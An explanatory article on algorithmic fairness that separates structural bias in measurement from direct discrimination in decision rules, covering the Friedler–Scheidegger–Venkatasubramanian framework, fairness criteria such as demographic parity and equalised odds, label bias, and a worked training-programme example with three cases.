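# Structural bias in measurement and direct discrimination in decision rules: where unequal treatment of groups arises

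## What does it mean for unequal treatment to arise in the measurement or in the decision?

Colleges, employers, lenders, hospitals and courts choose among people, and their choices often favour one social group over another. This unequal treatment can arise at two stages. First, someone measures a quality that can't be observed directly by using a record to represent it, such as a test score for ability, medical bills for need, or an arrest for criminal behaviour. Then a person or a computer program uses the records to make decisions. Structural bias arises in the measurement, when the records differ between groups in how well they represent the underlying quality. Direct discrimination arises in the decision, when the decision-maker's procedure treats groups differently even though their records are the same.

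Computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) paired the terms "structural bias" and "direct discrimination" in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* to explain why researchers kept proposing definitions of fairness that contradicted one another. (Lawyers use "direct discrimination" more narrowly.) The worry about measurement is much older. As Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, have examined the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s.

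### From construct to record to decision

Friedler and colleagues use college admission as their running example. An admissions office wants to admit people with the potential to do well, but it can't observe potential directly. The office might decide that potential depends largely on grit, roughly passion and perseverance in pursuit of a goal. It can't observe grit directly either, so it collects answers to a questionnaire about grit, school grades, and a score on the SAT, a standardised test that American colleges use in admissions. A committee or a formula then uses this information to admit or refuse the applicant.

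Potential and grit are constructs, qualities that the decision should rest on but that usually nobody can observe directly. The questionnaire score, grades and SAT result are proxies, recorded quantities that stand for a construct. The decision rule is the procedure the office uses to get from the file to a yes or no, whether people or software carry it out. Groups can fare differently when constructs are recorded as data or when that data is used to make the decision.

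The link between construct and data is structurally biased when the error differs by group. An applicant who slept badly before the SAT gets a score that is too low. This makes selection worse, but it isn't structural bias if bad nights are equally common in every group. The SAT's verbal questions may be an example of structural bias. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that those questions functioned differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on the score as a measure of ability in that group.

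Measurement can go wrong in this way even when the quantity is as easy to check as height. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Comparing the sexes using dating profiles would therefore exaggerate the real difference in height. Lending data can have a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that some records of past repayment cover only loans from formal banks, and that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels. A borrower from such a community may have repaid every loan but have little repayment history on file.

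A proxy can also stand in for the outcome a model is meant to predict. This matters a great deal in machine learning, because a model learns to reproduce whatever outcome its developers give it. Developers who want to predict reoffending generally have records of arrests instead. Developers who want to find the patients with the greatest medical needs have sometimes used the cost of care, though patients with poorer access to doctors have lower costs than others with the same needs. Structural bias in the recorded outcome is called label bias (the "label" is the outcome attached to each training example).

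Direct discrimination arises in the step from data to decision. An admissions office discriminates directly if it demands a higher SAT score from one group than from another. So does a committee whose members read two identical files and favor the one with the more familiar surname. Both can happen even when nothing is wrong with the scores or the files.

### Assumptions about what nobody can see

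Because the construct can't be observed, anyone who calls a process fair has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues name two assumptions that people make, often without stating them. "What you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) is the assumption that the recorded data represent the construct faithfully. An admissions office that ranks applicants only by SAT score and grades has in effect adopted it. "We're all equal" (WAE) is the assumption that the groups have the same distribution of the construct, so any sizeable gap in the scores must come from the scoring. On a weaker reading of WAE, the groups may differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, for instance because the difference comes from bad neighbourhood schools that the applicants didn't choose.

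WYSIWYG and WAE can both be true or both be false, although people often present them as rivals and they do support opposite conclusions in practice. This is possible because WYSIWYG concerns the relation between the construct and the data, while WAE concerns the construct alone. Both are true if the groups are equal and the test is good, and both are false if the groups differ and the measurement exaggerates the difference, as with height on the dating profiles.

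The two most common statistical tests of fairness lean on these assumptions. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Writing D = 1 for a favourable decision, and A and B for the groups:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

Parity has obvious appeal if one believes WAE. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to it. First, a college could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B, as long as it admitted the same percentage of each. Second, if the groups differ in the percentage of members who would graduate, parity forbids using even a perfect predictor of graduation.

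Their alternative, equalised odds, compares like with like. Let Y be the outcome that the decision-maker is trying to predict, with Y = 1 for a student who would graduate and Y = 0 for one who wouldn't. Equalised odds requires

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The condition for y = 1 gives both groups the same false negative rate, which is the share of eventual graduates whom the college turns away. The condition for y = 0 gives them the same false positive rate, which is the share of non-graduates whom it admits. A perfect predictor always meets both conditions. But Hardt and colleagues treat Y as the true outcome, and in practice Y is what someone recorded. If Y is an arrest, and the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, then the error rates are equal only when measured against a biased record. Mitchell and colleagues give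 this as one reason people return to demographic parity, which does not use Y.

### Real differences with an unjust past

Some gaps between groups in the data come from historical bias rather than from measurement error or the decision rule. Historical bias is a real group difference in the construct that past injustice helped to produce. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, stress that it remains even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled. The objection is to the state of the world, which the data may record correctly.

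*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) illustrates the contrast with two loan examples. In the first, a bank uses the number of days an applicant worked in the past three years as a proxy for job stability. A woman who took maternity leave will have a lower count than a man whose job is equally secure, so the bank underestimates her job stability. This is structural bias. In the second, employers have long shut a group out of good jobs, so its members have lower incomes and default more often. The bank assesses their risk correctly, but the employers' earlier injustice has left them less able to repay.

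Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, capture this by adding a stage at the start of the chain. People start with some innate potential, and their families, schools and early jobs turn it into the abilities they have when an employer assesses them. They use "life's bias" to mean whatever makes groups with the same potential end up with different abilities, and they leave open how much of it is unjust. They also rename structural bias "measurement bias", because in everyday speech "structural" suggests poor schools and segregated housing, which would count here as sources of historical bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds little consensus on how to classify biases.

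Whether the bias lies in the test itself depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A low score that reflects bad schooling may accurately measure what an applicant can do now, but it misrepresents the potential they were born with. If a college wants to admit people by that potential, what looked like historical bias becomes structural bias. Friedler and colleagues regard both current ability and innate potential as reasonable bases for admission.

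### One gap, three causes

An invented example shows how these possibilities differ. A training programme receives 2,000 applications from group A and 2,000 from group B. Each applicant is either qualified or unqualified, but the programme knows only whether they passed an entrance test. In group A, 1,000 applicants are qualified and 1,000 are not. The test passes 900 of the qualified applicants (90%) and 100 of the unqualified ones (10%), and the programme admits all 1,000 who passed.

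From group B the programme admits only 800. The table gives three different ways for that to happen.

| | Qualified | Qualified who pass | Unqualified who pass | All who pass | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, in every case | 1,000 | 90% of 1,000 = 900 | 10% of 1,000 = 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Group B, case 1: faulty test | 1,000 | 70% of 1,000 = 700 | 10% of 1,000 = 100 | 800 | 800 |
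| Group B, case 2: unequal rule | 1,000 | 90% of 1,000 = 900 | 10% of 1,000 = 100 | 1,000 | 80% of 1,000 = 800 |
| Group B, case 3: real difference | 750 | 90% of 750 = 675 | 10% of 1,250 = 125 | 800 | 800 |

In case 1, groups A and B have the same number of qualified people, but the test fails 100 of them in group A and 300 in group B. This is structural bias without direct discrimination, because the unequal treatment arises in the test and the programme treats everyone who passes the same way, regardless of group.

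In Case 2, the unequal treatment arises in the decision instead. The test works equally well in both groups, and 1,000 people from group B pass it. The programme then turns away 200 of them, but nobody from group A who passed. If it refuses qualified and unqualified people in B who passed at the same rate, 180 of the 200 are qualified.

In case 3 the test is as accurate for B as for A and the programme again admits everyone who passes, so there is neither structural bias nor direct discrimination. Group B has 250 fewer qualified applicants, so 225 fewer of its qualified applicants and 25 more of its unqualified applicants pass, for a net loss of 200 passes. The shortage may itself result from historical bias if, say, the schools that most of group B attended never taught the mathematics that the training requires. It may also have a more innocent cause, such as where the programme advertised,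 and the counts would be the same.

WAE, read literally, is true in cases 1 and 2 and false in case 3. WYSIWYG is false in case 1 and holds in the other two, apart from errors that affect both groups at the same rate. Demographic parity fails in all three cases, with 50% of A's applicants admitted against 40% of B's, so one can't identify the case from admission rates alone. Real programmes can combine features of all three cases.

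### Why the source matters

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves because its training data had included too few of them. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, trained on scores that human assessors gave to past candidates, and it rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but the results don't change. He already had plenty of scores, but they were a poor proxy for being qualified, and the new ones repeated the same error.

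The story is made up, but the idea behind it has experimental support. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately degraded the training data in seven datasets popular in fairness research. In some runs they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group. In others they introduced artificial label bias by changing that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They also varied how easily a model could infer group membership from the other data. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than researchers in the field usually assume, while label bias could do far more harm when the other data revealed group membership. The unaltered data was not necessarily free of bias, though, since one of the seven datasets, on reoffending, relies on records of re-arrest.

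Knowing that a gap exists also isn't enough to determine how much of it to remove. Adriaensen and colleagues generated artificial data in which the groups really differed in the outcome, then added label bias. The established methods they tried reduced the gap between groups to zero, removing the real difference along with the false one. Their own method removed roughly the false part and kept the rest. However, they had supplied it with how often the bias occurred, which someone facing a real admissions gap would need to find out.

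In case 1, a better test would help the qualified people in group B who fail the current one. It would do little for the 200 people in case 2 who passed but were refused, because there the training programme has to change its rule. In case 3, an investigator could examine both the test and the rule and find no unequal treatment, and narrowing the gap at its source would require action before people apply.

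## How have the two been defined mathematically?

In the training-programme example, one could find the source of the gap by comparing groups A and B at each stage. Friedler and colleagues generalised this comparison. They represent people's qualities, their records and the decisions about them as three sets of points with distances between the points. There is structural bias if measurement changes distances between groups much more than distances within groups, and direct discrimination if the decision rule does so.

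The use of distances comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which proposed that a fair procedure treats similar people similarly. Every pair of people has a distance, which is small if they are alike for the purpose of the decision, and their treatment may differ by no more than that distance. Dwork and colleagues assume that somebody, perhaps a regulator or a civil rights organisation, will supply the right distances, and admit that justifying this assumption is one of the hardest parts of their approach. Friedler and colleagues studied the case where the only available distances come from flawed records.

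### Three spaces

A metric space is a set of points with a distance d between any two of them. Distances are never negative, the distance from p to q equals the distance from q to p, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality).

The framework has three such spaces. In the construct space, people who are close together are really alike in the qualities the decision should rest on. In the observed space, the same people are close together if their records are alike. The decision space contains the possible decisions. For college admission, these might be yes and no, at a distance of 1 from each other, or points on a scale such as a predicted grade. Measurement maps each person from the construct space to the observed space, and the decision rule maps each record to a decision.

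The simplest way to judge one of these steps, f, is by its distortion. This is the smallest number ρ for which

|d(p, q) − d′(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ for every pair of people p and q,

where d is the distance before the step and d′ the distance after it. Suppose that two applicants are 5 points apart in ability and 12 points apart on a test that uses the same scale. The test has changed the distance between them by 7, so its distortion is at least 7. One badly measured pair is enough to make the distortion large, and the number gives no hint of whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

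### Distances between groups and between spaces

For groups, Friedler and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. It is the least average distance over which one would have to move the members of group A to make their distribution match that of group B:

W(A, B) = min over ν of ∑ ν(a, b) d(a, b)

Here ν is a coupling, a plan for how much of group A to move from each position a to each position b. If every member of A scores exactly 10 points more than a counterpart in B, the Wasserstein distance is 10. With yes-or-no data, the distance is the difference in rates, so it is 0.10 if a college admits 50% of A and 40% of B.

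The Wasserstein distance compares groups inside one space, but bias concerns what happens on the way from one space to another. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares the shapes of two different spaces, X and Y. It uses the pairing between the points of X and the points of Y that best preserves the distances among them, and averages whatever mismatch remains:

GW(X, Y) = ½ min over ν of ∑ ν(x, y) ν(x′, y′) |d(x, x′) − d′(y, y′)|

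This is a simple case of the formula in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026). The formula printed in the 2016 paper omits ν from the sum, which leaves nothing to minimise.

The 2016 paper also understates the difficulty of computing the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. It gives a running time that grows with the sixth power of the number of points. But Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Many papers had asserted this without a correct proof. Soh found a simpler proof for the version with squared differences, by showing that a famous hard problem, deciding whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once, can be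 rewritten as a Gromov-Wasserstein problem.

In practice, people use approximate methods that may miss the best pairing. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) restates the framework in terms of probabilities, partly because the Gromov-Wasserstein version is hard to compute and reason about.

### Group skew

Friedler and colleagues combine these distances into a single number, group skew. Suppose that there are k groups. To get the within-group distance, compute the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between each group before the step and the same group after it, and take the average over the k groups. To get the between-groups distance, shrink each group to a single point, with Wasserstein distances between the points. Then compute the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between this small space before the step and after it, and divide by the number of pairs of groups, k(k −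 1)/2. Finally,

group skew = between-groups distance / within-group distance.

There is structural bias if the skew from construct space to observed space exceeds a threshold t, chosen by the analyst, and direct discrimination if the skew from observed space to decision space exceeds t. A whole process is non-discriminatory if the skew from construct space to decision space is at most t. Poe and El Mestari (2023) point out in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that, of the three, only direct discrimination is defined between two observable spaces.

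The division serves a purpose similar to comparing variation between and within groups in statistics. It is meant to allow for the fact that a crude test may change many distances without treating any group differently.

The three cases of the training programme show how well this works. Qualified, passed and admitted each count as 1, and their opposites as 0. The Wasserstein distance between A and B at each stage is then the gap between the percentages of each group that score 1. For two groups of equal size, the between-groups distance is a quarter of the change in that gap.

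| | Gap in qualified | Gap in passing | Gap in admission | Change made by the test | Change made by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: faulty test | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Case 2: unequal rule | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| Case 3: real difference | 12.5 points | 10 points | 10 points | 2.5 points | 0 points |

In cases 1 and 2, the change appears at the right step. Case 3 is more awkward because the test narrows the gap even though it has the same error rates in both groups. Those errors make the pass rates more alike than the true rates of qualification.

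Dividing the between-groups distance by the within-group distance does not solve this problem. In case 1, 50% of group B are qualified and 40% pass, so the best pairing leaves 10% of the group mismatched. The distance between two people changes when exactly one of them is mismatched, which happens for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. The formula halves this to 0.09. In group A, 50% are qualified and 50% pass, which gives 0, so the within-group distance is the average of the two values, 0.045. The between-groups distance is ¼ × 0.10 = 0.025, and the skew is 0.025/0.045, or about 0.56. The same steps for case 3 give 0.00625/0.0122, or about 0.51.

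So the skew is almost the same for a test that fails many of B's qualified applicants as for one that is equally accurate in both groups. This is partly because the Gromov-Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on which person is which. In group A, the test fails 100 qualified people and passes 100 unqualified ones, but these errors cancel out in the totals and add nothing to the within-group distance. Comparing the error rates directly distinguishes the two cases.

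The formula doesn't account for direction either. If a test turned a 10-point lead for A into a 10-point lead for B, the groups would still be 10 points apart, so the between-groups distance would be zero.

In cases 1 and 3 the programme admits exactly those who pass, so its rule changes no distances and the skew of the rule is 0/0. To avoid this, Friedler and colleagues shift every point at random by up to a small distance δ before they compute anything. This smoothing adds an amount roughly the size of δ to both the numerator and the denominator. The 0.56 and 0.51 above don't include smoothing, which would make them depend on δ.

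### What follows from each assumption

Friedler and colleagues formalize the two assumptions about the unobservable construct as axioms. Under WYSIWYG, the distortion between the construct space and the observed space is at most some small ε. Under WAE, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups in the construct space is less than some small ε. They then ask what kind of decision rule gives a good result under each axiom.

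Under WYSIWYG, the goal is fairness to individuals, meaning that people who are close in the construct space should receive close decisions. An individual fairness mechanism achieves this by having low distortion from records to decisions. It must also use every possible decision at least once, which excludes the trivial solution of admitting everyone or no one. If two people are at most ε apart in the construct space, measurement changes any distance by at most α, and the rule changes any distance by at most β, then adding these bounds shows that their decisions are at most ε + α + β apart. For example, if two applicants are 3 points apart in ability, with α = 2 and β = 1, their decisions differ by at most 6.

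This guarantees consistency but not accuracy. A rule that ranked all applicants in exactly the reverse order of merit would preserve every distance and so have no distortion. Dwork and colleagues deal with accuracy separately, by letting the decision-maker minimise a measure of loss among all the rules that meet the fairness condition.

Even if WYSIWYG holds, the guarantee also fails when decisions are discrete and people with nearly identical records fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. For example, if a college's pass mark is 70, applicants who score 69 and 70 receive opposite decisions, although by WYSIWYG they have almost the same ability. If nobody scores between 60 and 80, there are no such pairs and the argument does not apply.

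Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by having the rule assign chances. A college could raise the chance of admission steadily from 0% at a test score of 60 to 100% at 80, so that a score of 69 gives a 45% chance and a score of 70 gives 50%. Similar people are then treated similarly in that they have similar odds, though one may still be admitted and the other rejected.

Under WAE the goal is non-discrimination, meaning low group skew from the construct space to the decision space. The suitable kind of rule is a group fairness mechanism, which keeps the Wasserstein distance between the groups' decisions below some ε′. With yes-or-no decisions this is demographic parity with a little slack. Friedler and colleagues prove that under WAE such a rule keeps the end-to-end skew to at most

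max(ε, ε′)/δ.

The numerator comes from the gaps between groups before and after the rule is applied. By WAE, the gap between any two groups starts between 0 and ε, and the rule makes it end between 0 and ε′, so it can't have changed by more than the larger of ε and ε′. The denominator comes from the smoothing, which they assume keeps the within-group distance from falling below δ.

The proof assumes nothing about the measurement, so the result holds however biased the records are. The result also does not restrict which members of a group the college admits. Hardt and colleagues objected to parity using the example of a college that chooses carefully in group A and at random in group B, which still satisfies parity.

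The strength of the bound depends on δ, which the analyst chooses. With ε = ε′ = 0.01, setting δ to 0.1 gives a bound of 0.1, and setting δ to 0.001 gives a bound of 10, for the same people and the same decisions. A large δ makes almost any process look good by this measure because it outweighs the differences that the skew is supposed to detect. The proof also omits the noise that smoothing adds to the numerator, and including it would weaken the bound by roughly a constant. The theorem therefore supports a qualitative conclusion (if the groups start equal and end equal, the process as a whole hasn't driven them apart) better than any particular number.

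### Using a rule under the wrong assumption

Friedler and colleagues also describe what goes wrong when the decision rule doesn't match the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that group A is ahead of group B by 5 points in ability, but a biased test shows it ahead by 15. A group fairness mechanism reduces the gap in decisions to 0. That is 5 points less than the gap in ability, so A's members as a group receive worse decisions than their ability warrants. An individual fairness mechanism treats the test scores as accurate and leaves a gap of 15. That is 10 points more than the gap in ability, so B's members as a group receive worse decisions than their ability warrants.

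Neither axiom is true in this example. The right correction would remove 10 points and leave 5, but finding it requires knowing how large the bias is.

If WYSIWYG holds, measurement adds no skew of its own, so a process without direct discrimination is also fair to groups, as Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) note when they summarize the framework in *Fairness in Ranking*. Groups that really differ will still receive different decisions.

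Dwork and colleagues had in effect already shown that the conflict between treating individuals alike and treating groups alike disappears when both axioms hold. They proved that if a rule treats similar people similarly, the difference in average treatment between two groups can't exceed the Wasserstein distance between them, which they call the earthmover distance. If the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, such a rule produces near-parity even when parity isn't imposed. If the distributions are far apart, the condition allows a large disparity. When distances run from 0 to 1, there is always a rule that satisfies the condition and reaches the bound.

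### Why a corrective rule counts as direct discrimination

Suppose the groups are equal in ability, but a biased test puts group B 10 points behind. A college that knows this adds 10 points to the score of every applicant from B. The gap between the groups goes from 0 in ability to 10 on the test and back to 0 in the decision, so the rule changes the gap by as much as the test did.

By the definitions above, this rule is directly discriminatory. Adding the same number of points to every score in B does not change the distances within each group, so only the smoothing limits the rule's skew. This seems odd at first, because the process as a whole is now free of discrimination.

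It isn't a quirk of this example. Write M for the between-groups distance of the measurement, R for that of the rule, and E for that of the whole process from construct to decision. By the triangle inequality, M ≤ R + E, and therefore

R ≥ M − E.

Breitung and colleagues prove the triangle inequality for Gromov-Wasserstein distances between networks with equal numbers of points, and for two equal groups it follows from arithmetic on the gaps. If the measurement has moved the groups apart, the whole process can avoid doing so (E = 0) only if R is at least as large as M. This applies to any successful correction, including one that doesn't use group membership and instead gives, for example, more weight to school grades than to test scores.

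A rule could still keep its skew low by also distorting the distances within each group, because these are in the denominator. It would then look less discriminatory only because it treated individuals less consistently.

Friedler and colleagues describe people who believe in structural bias as wanting to avoid both structural bias and direct discrimination. But a college that has only biased records can't have both a neutral rule and a neutral outcome. A rule that preserves the distances between groups in the records passes the bias on to the decisions, while a rule that undoes the bias meets the definition of direct discrimination. Direct discrimination in this formal sense therefore describes what a rule does to the data, and a high value doesn't establish that the rule is unjust.

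*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains that such a rule treats people differently by group because it assumes that members of one group find it harder to get a given score, so equal scores reflect unequal abilities. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025), which builds on the same framework, likewise requires equivalent treatment for people with the same aptitude, even if that aptitude shows up differently in the records of men and women.

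Dwork and colleagues suggest making the correction earlier, in the distances. They describe one philosophy behind affirmative action as the view that existing measures miss potential that people had no chance to develop. On this view, one of the strongest applicants in a disadvantaged group should count as similar to one of the strongest in the other group, even if their scores differ. They would therefore adjust distances between the groups without changing distances within each group, except perhaps by rescaling them. They mention that some college admissions offices already add a certain number of points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students.

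Whether the rule is directly discriminatory then depends on where the record ends and the rule begins. If the college adds the 10 points while scoring the test, the corrected scores are the record, and the rule applied to them needs no correction for bias. If it adds the same 10 points while choosing among applicants, the rule is directly discriminatory, even though the same people get in.

### Separate spaces for inputs and outcomes

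The 2016 framework has another weakness in how it treats the outcome a model is supposed to predict. The paper lists college performance and reoffending as examples in the decision space, alongside decisions such as yes and no. The framework has no separate place to represent the difference between committing another crime and being arrested for one.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian published a revised version in 2021 that has four spaces instead of three. Poe and El Mestari, who doubt that unobservable spaces add much besides confusion, give a clear summary of it. The revised version splits the information about people into construct features, such as intelligence or frugality, and observed features, such as an IQ score or a ratio of debt to credit. It then splits what it calls decisions in the same way. Success in college and creditworthiness are construct decisions, while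 a college grade average and a loan default are observed ones. ("Outcomes" would be a more natural word for most of these.)

Structural bias can now enter through the information about people or through the record of outcomes. A lender might have accurate information about applicants' incomes and debts but a biased record of who repaid past loans. This is label bias, which was hard to represent in the three-space version. Another lender might have a reliable record of repayment but poor information about one group's finances.

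The axioms can likewise be assumed separately for inputs and outcomes, so a developer can trust one and distrust the other. Using equalised odds means treating the recorded outcomes as correct, which amounts to assuming WYSIWYG for outcomes. Developers who use demographic parity are usually assuming WAE for outcomes. But many methods that enforce parity leave the input data unchanged, so they implicitly assume WYSIWYG for inputs. The 2021 version treats this combination as common and consistent, since the two assumptions are about different data.

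The definitions of fairness and non-discrimination also changed. In 2016 they described the path from a person's true qualities to the actual decision. In 2021 they described an ideal path from true qualities to the outcome the person ought to have, which a working system can only approximate using records of the qualities and outcomes. Guaranteeing that similar individuals receive similar outcomes therefore requires assuming WYSIWYG for both the features and the outcomes.

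The revised version drops the formula for group skew and describes it only in words, as how differently a step maps groups as a whole. This avoids the hard computation, the choice of δ and the odd result for case 3, but anyone who wants a number has to choose another measure.

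## Can the data show which of the two caused a disparity?

Recorded data can sometimes show that a rule treats groups differently, but not whether a test result means the same thing in each group. That depends on the construct the test is meant to measure, which nobody recorded. The three cases of the training programme illustrate this limit.

A journalist who obtains only the applicants' groups and the decisions cannot tell whether the disparity comes from the faulty test (case 1), the unequal rule (case 2) or the real difference in qualification (case 3). In all three cases, 50% of group A and 40% of group B are admitted.

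If the journalist also gets the test results, they can identify case 2, because only there did the programme refuse people who had passed. Even in case 2, the results don't prove that the test is sound, because B's applicants could have been better qualified than A's and still passed at the same rate.

Cases 1 and 3 still look identical, with 800 passes and 1,200 failures in group B. Let q be the share of B who are qualified, s the pass rate among the qualified and f the pass rate among the unqualified. Then

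pass rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f.

The journalist knows that the left side is 40% but knows none of the three quantities on the right. Case 1 fits (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), and so does case 3 (0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1). A third possibility also fits, in which 60% of the group are qualified, more than in A, but the test passes only 60% of those who are qualified (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). Results from a million more applicants would make the 40% more precise but would not show which of these possibilities is true.

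A second assessment that everyone has good reason to trust would help. Suppose the programme gives one to 200 applicants drawn at random from B. About 100 of them would be qualified in case 1, and about 75 in case 3. Either number would typically vary by about 7 through chance, so the two cases are fairly easy to tell apart.

| | Admitted, A and B | Admitted among those who passed, A and B | Qualified on the trusted retest, A and B |
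|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: faulty test | 50% and 40% | 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% |
| Case 2: unequal rule | 50% and 40% | 100% and 80% | 50% and 50% |
| Case 3: real difference | 50% and 40% | 100% and 100% | 50% and 37.5% |

The sample has to include people who failed the first test. Among admitted B applicants, 87.5% are qualified in case 1 and 84.4% in case 3, so following up only the trainees would do little to distinguish the cases. Among B applicants who failed, 25% are qualified in case 1 and about 6% in case 3. The retest must also work equally well in both groups, or its results could be biased too.

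### Different rules behind the same data

An investigator can often see the score a rule produced but not the record it was based on. Hardt and colleagues call a test of fairness "oblivious" if it uses only people's groups, outcomes and scores. They proved that no such test can distinguish between two lenders whom most people would judge differently.

The first lender profiles applicants by group. It adds a number that stands for the applicant's group, such as one based on the languages spoken at home, to a measure of financial activity that is related to group only through repayment. The second lender doesn't use group at all. It uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment.

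Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that groups, repayments and scores match exactly across the two scenarios. In both, about 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. The distribution of scores among those who repay is also the same in both scenarios, as is the distribution among those who don't. Any oblivious test that classifies the first lender as discriminatory must therefore classify the second the same way. Seeing all the inputs doesn't help much either, because one can construct the data so that the wealth figure equals the sum of the other two. The investigator has to know what the numbers mean, or assume something about what causes what.

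In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply the causal approach to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Using three methods, they compared Black defendants with others who had similar recorded characteristics and found that Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher. They also report that common models trained on these data enlarge the disparity, so they attribute part of the bias to the dataset and part to the model.

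This division depends on what Cofone and Khern-am-nuai hold equal, which includes criminal history. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, two defendants with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of crimes. Comparing people with equal records can expose a difference like the one in case 2, but it can't show whether equal records reflect equal conduct, which separates case 1 from case 3. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.

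### Fairness statistics computed on a biased record

Most of the usual fairness statistics have the same problem, because they treat a recorded outcome as the truth. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, give the example of a company that trains a model to predict employees' performance reviews and then checks its fairness against those same reviews. If managers underrate one group, the model can pass the check by reproducing their low ratings.

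In Case 1, suppose passing the test is the recorded outcome. The programme admits everyone who passed and nobody who failed, so its false negative and false positive rates are zero in both groups, and equalised odds holds perfectly. Yet the programme turns away 10% of the applicants from A who are actually qualified and 30% of those from B.

A biased record can make the accuracy gap between groups appear to shrink while it is growing, so a developer who tries to reduce the measured gap might well widen the real one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports experiments on programs that outline objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the correct outlines in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. As they increased the corruption from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted outlines,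 but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones.

The error can also produce a false alarm. *False Confidence* (2026) describes an audit of a model that outlines the bones of the neck in 76 medical images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with human experts was about 0.89. Its agreement with labels from another model was higher, about 0.97, because both models had learned partly from the same expert labels. The scores against the other model's labels also varied about four times less within each age group, and a small difference between ages became statistically significant. Patients over 60 had the worst results by either standard, but the differences were at most 2.7 points, and the paper attributes them to degeneration that makes older spines harder to outline.

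The kind of error in the recorded outcome determines which statistics are wrong. Demographic parity doesn't use that outcome, so errors in it can't affect whether parity holds. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that equal false positive rates can also be unaffected by some errors. Suppose the record lists a random selection of one group's unqualified members as qualified. The people still listed as unqualified are a random selection of the group's truly unqualified members, so the group's measured false positive rate is still correct. Its measured true positive rate is wrong, because the people listed as qualified now include some who aren't.

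### Which assumption supports which test

If the data can't settle what lies behind them, one can still ask what each fairness test would achieve under each assumption. Yeom and Tschantz do this using a criterion that they call disparity amplification. Let Y* be the construct, here whether an applicant is really qualified, and D the decision. With yes-or-no data, a rule amplifies disparity if

|P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B)| > |P(Y* = 1 | A) − P(Y* = 1 | B)|.

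In words, the gap in decisions is larger than the real gap between the groups. When there are more than two categories, Yeom and Tschantz replace each side with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all the categories.

Cases 1 and 2 show amplification, because there is a 10-point gap in admissions but no real gap between the groups. Case 3 doesn't, because its real gap is 12.5 points. The criterion can't be used to tell whether the test or the rule is responsible, and it usually can't be computed, because it contains Y*. Yeom and Tschantz use it to reason about fairness tests that can be computed. They say an assumption supports a fairness test if, under that assumption, any rule that passes is free of amplification and a perfectly accurate rule would pass.

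WAE supports demographic parity in this sense. Parity makes the left side zero, which can't exceed the right, and if the groups really are equal, a perfect rule admits them at equal rates. If they aren't equal, the share of correct decisions under parity, averaged over the two groups, can be at most 1 minus half the real gap. In case 3 that limit is 93.75%, which the programme could reach by admitting every qualified applicant plus 250 unqualified ones from B.

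WYSIWYG supports equalised odds because, if the record is accurate, the rule can't amplify the real gap between groups. Qualified people in both groups have the same chance t of admission, and unqualified people have the same chance u. The admission rate in a group with a qualified share q is qt + (1 − q)u, so the gap in admissions is the real gap multiplied by the difference between t and u, which can't be more than 1. In case 3, the admissions gap is 12.5 points × (0.9 − 0.1) = 10 points. If the record is biased, as in case 1, equalised odds no longer guarantees that the admissions gap will be no larger than the real one.

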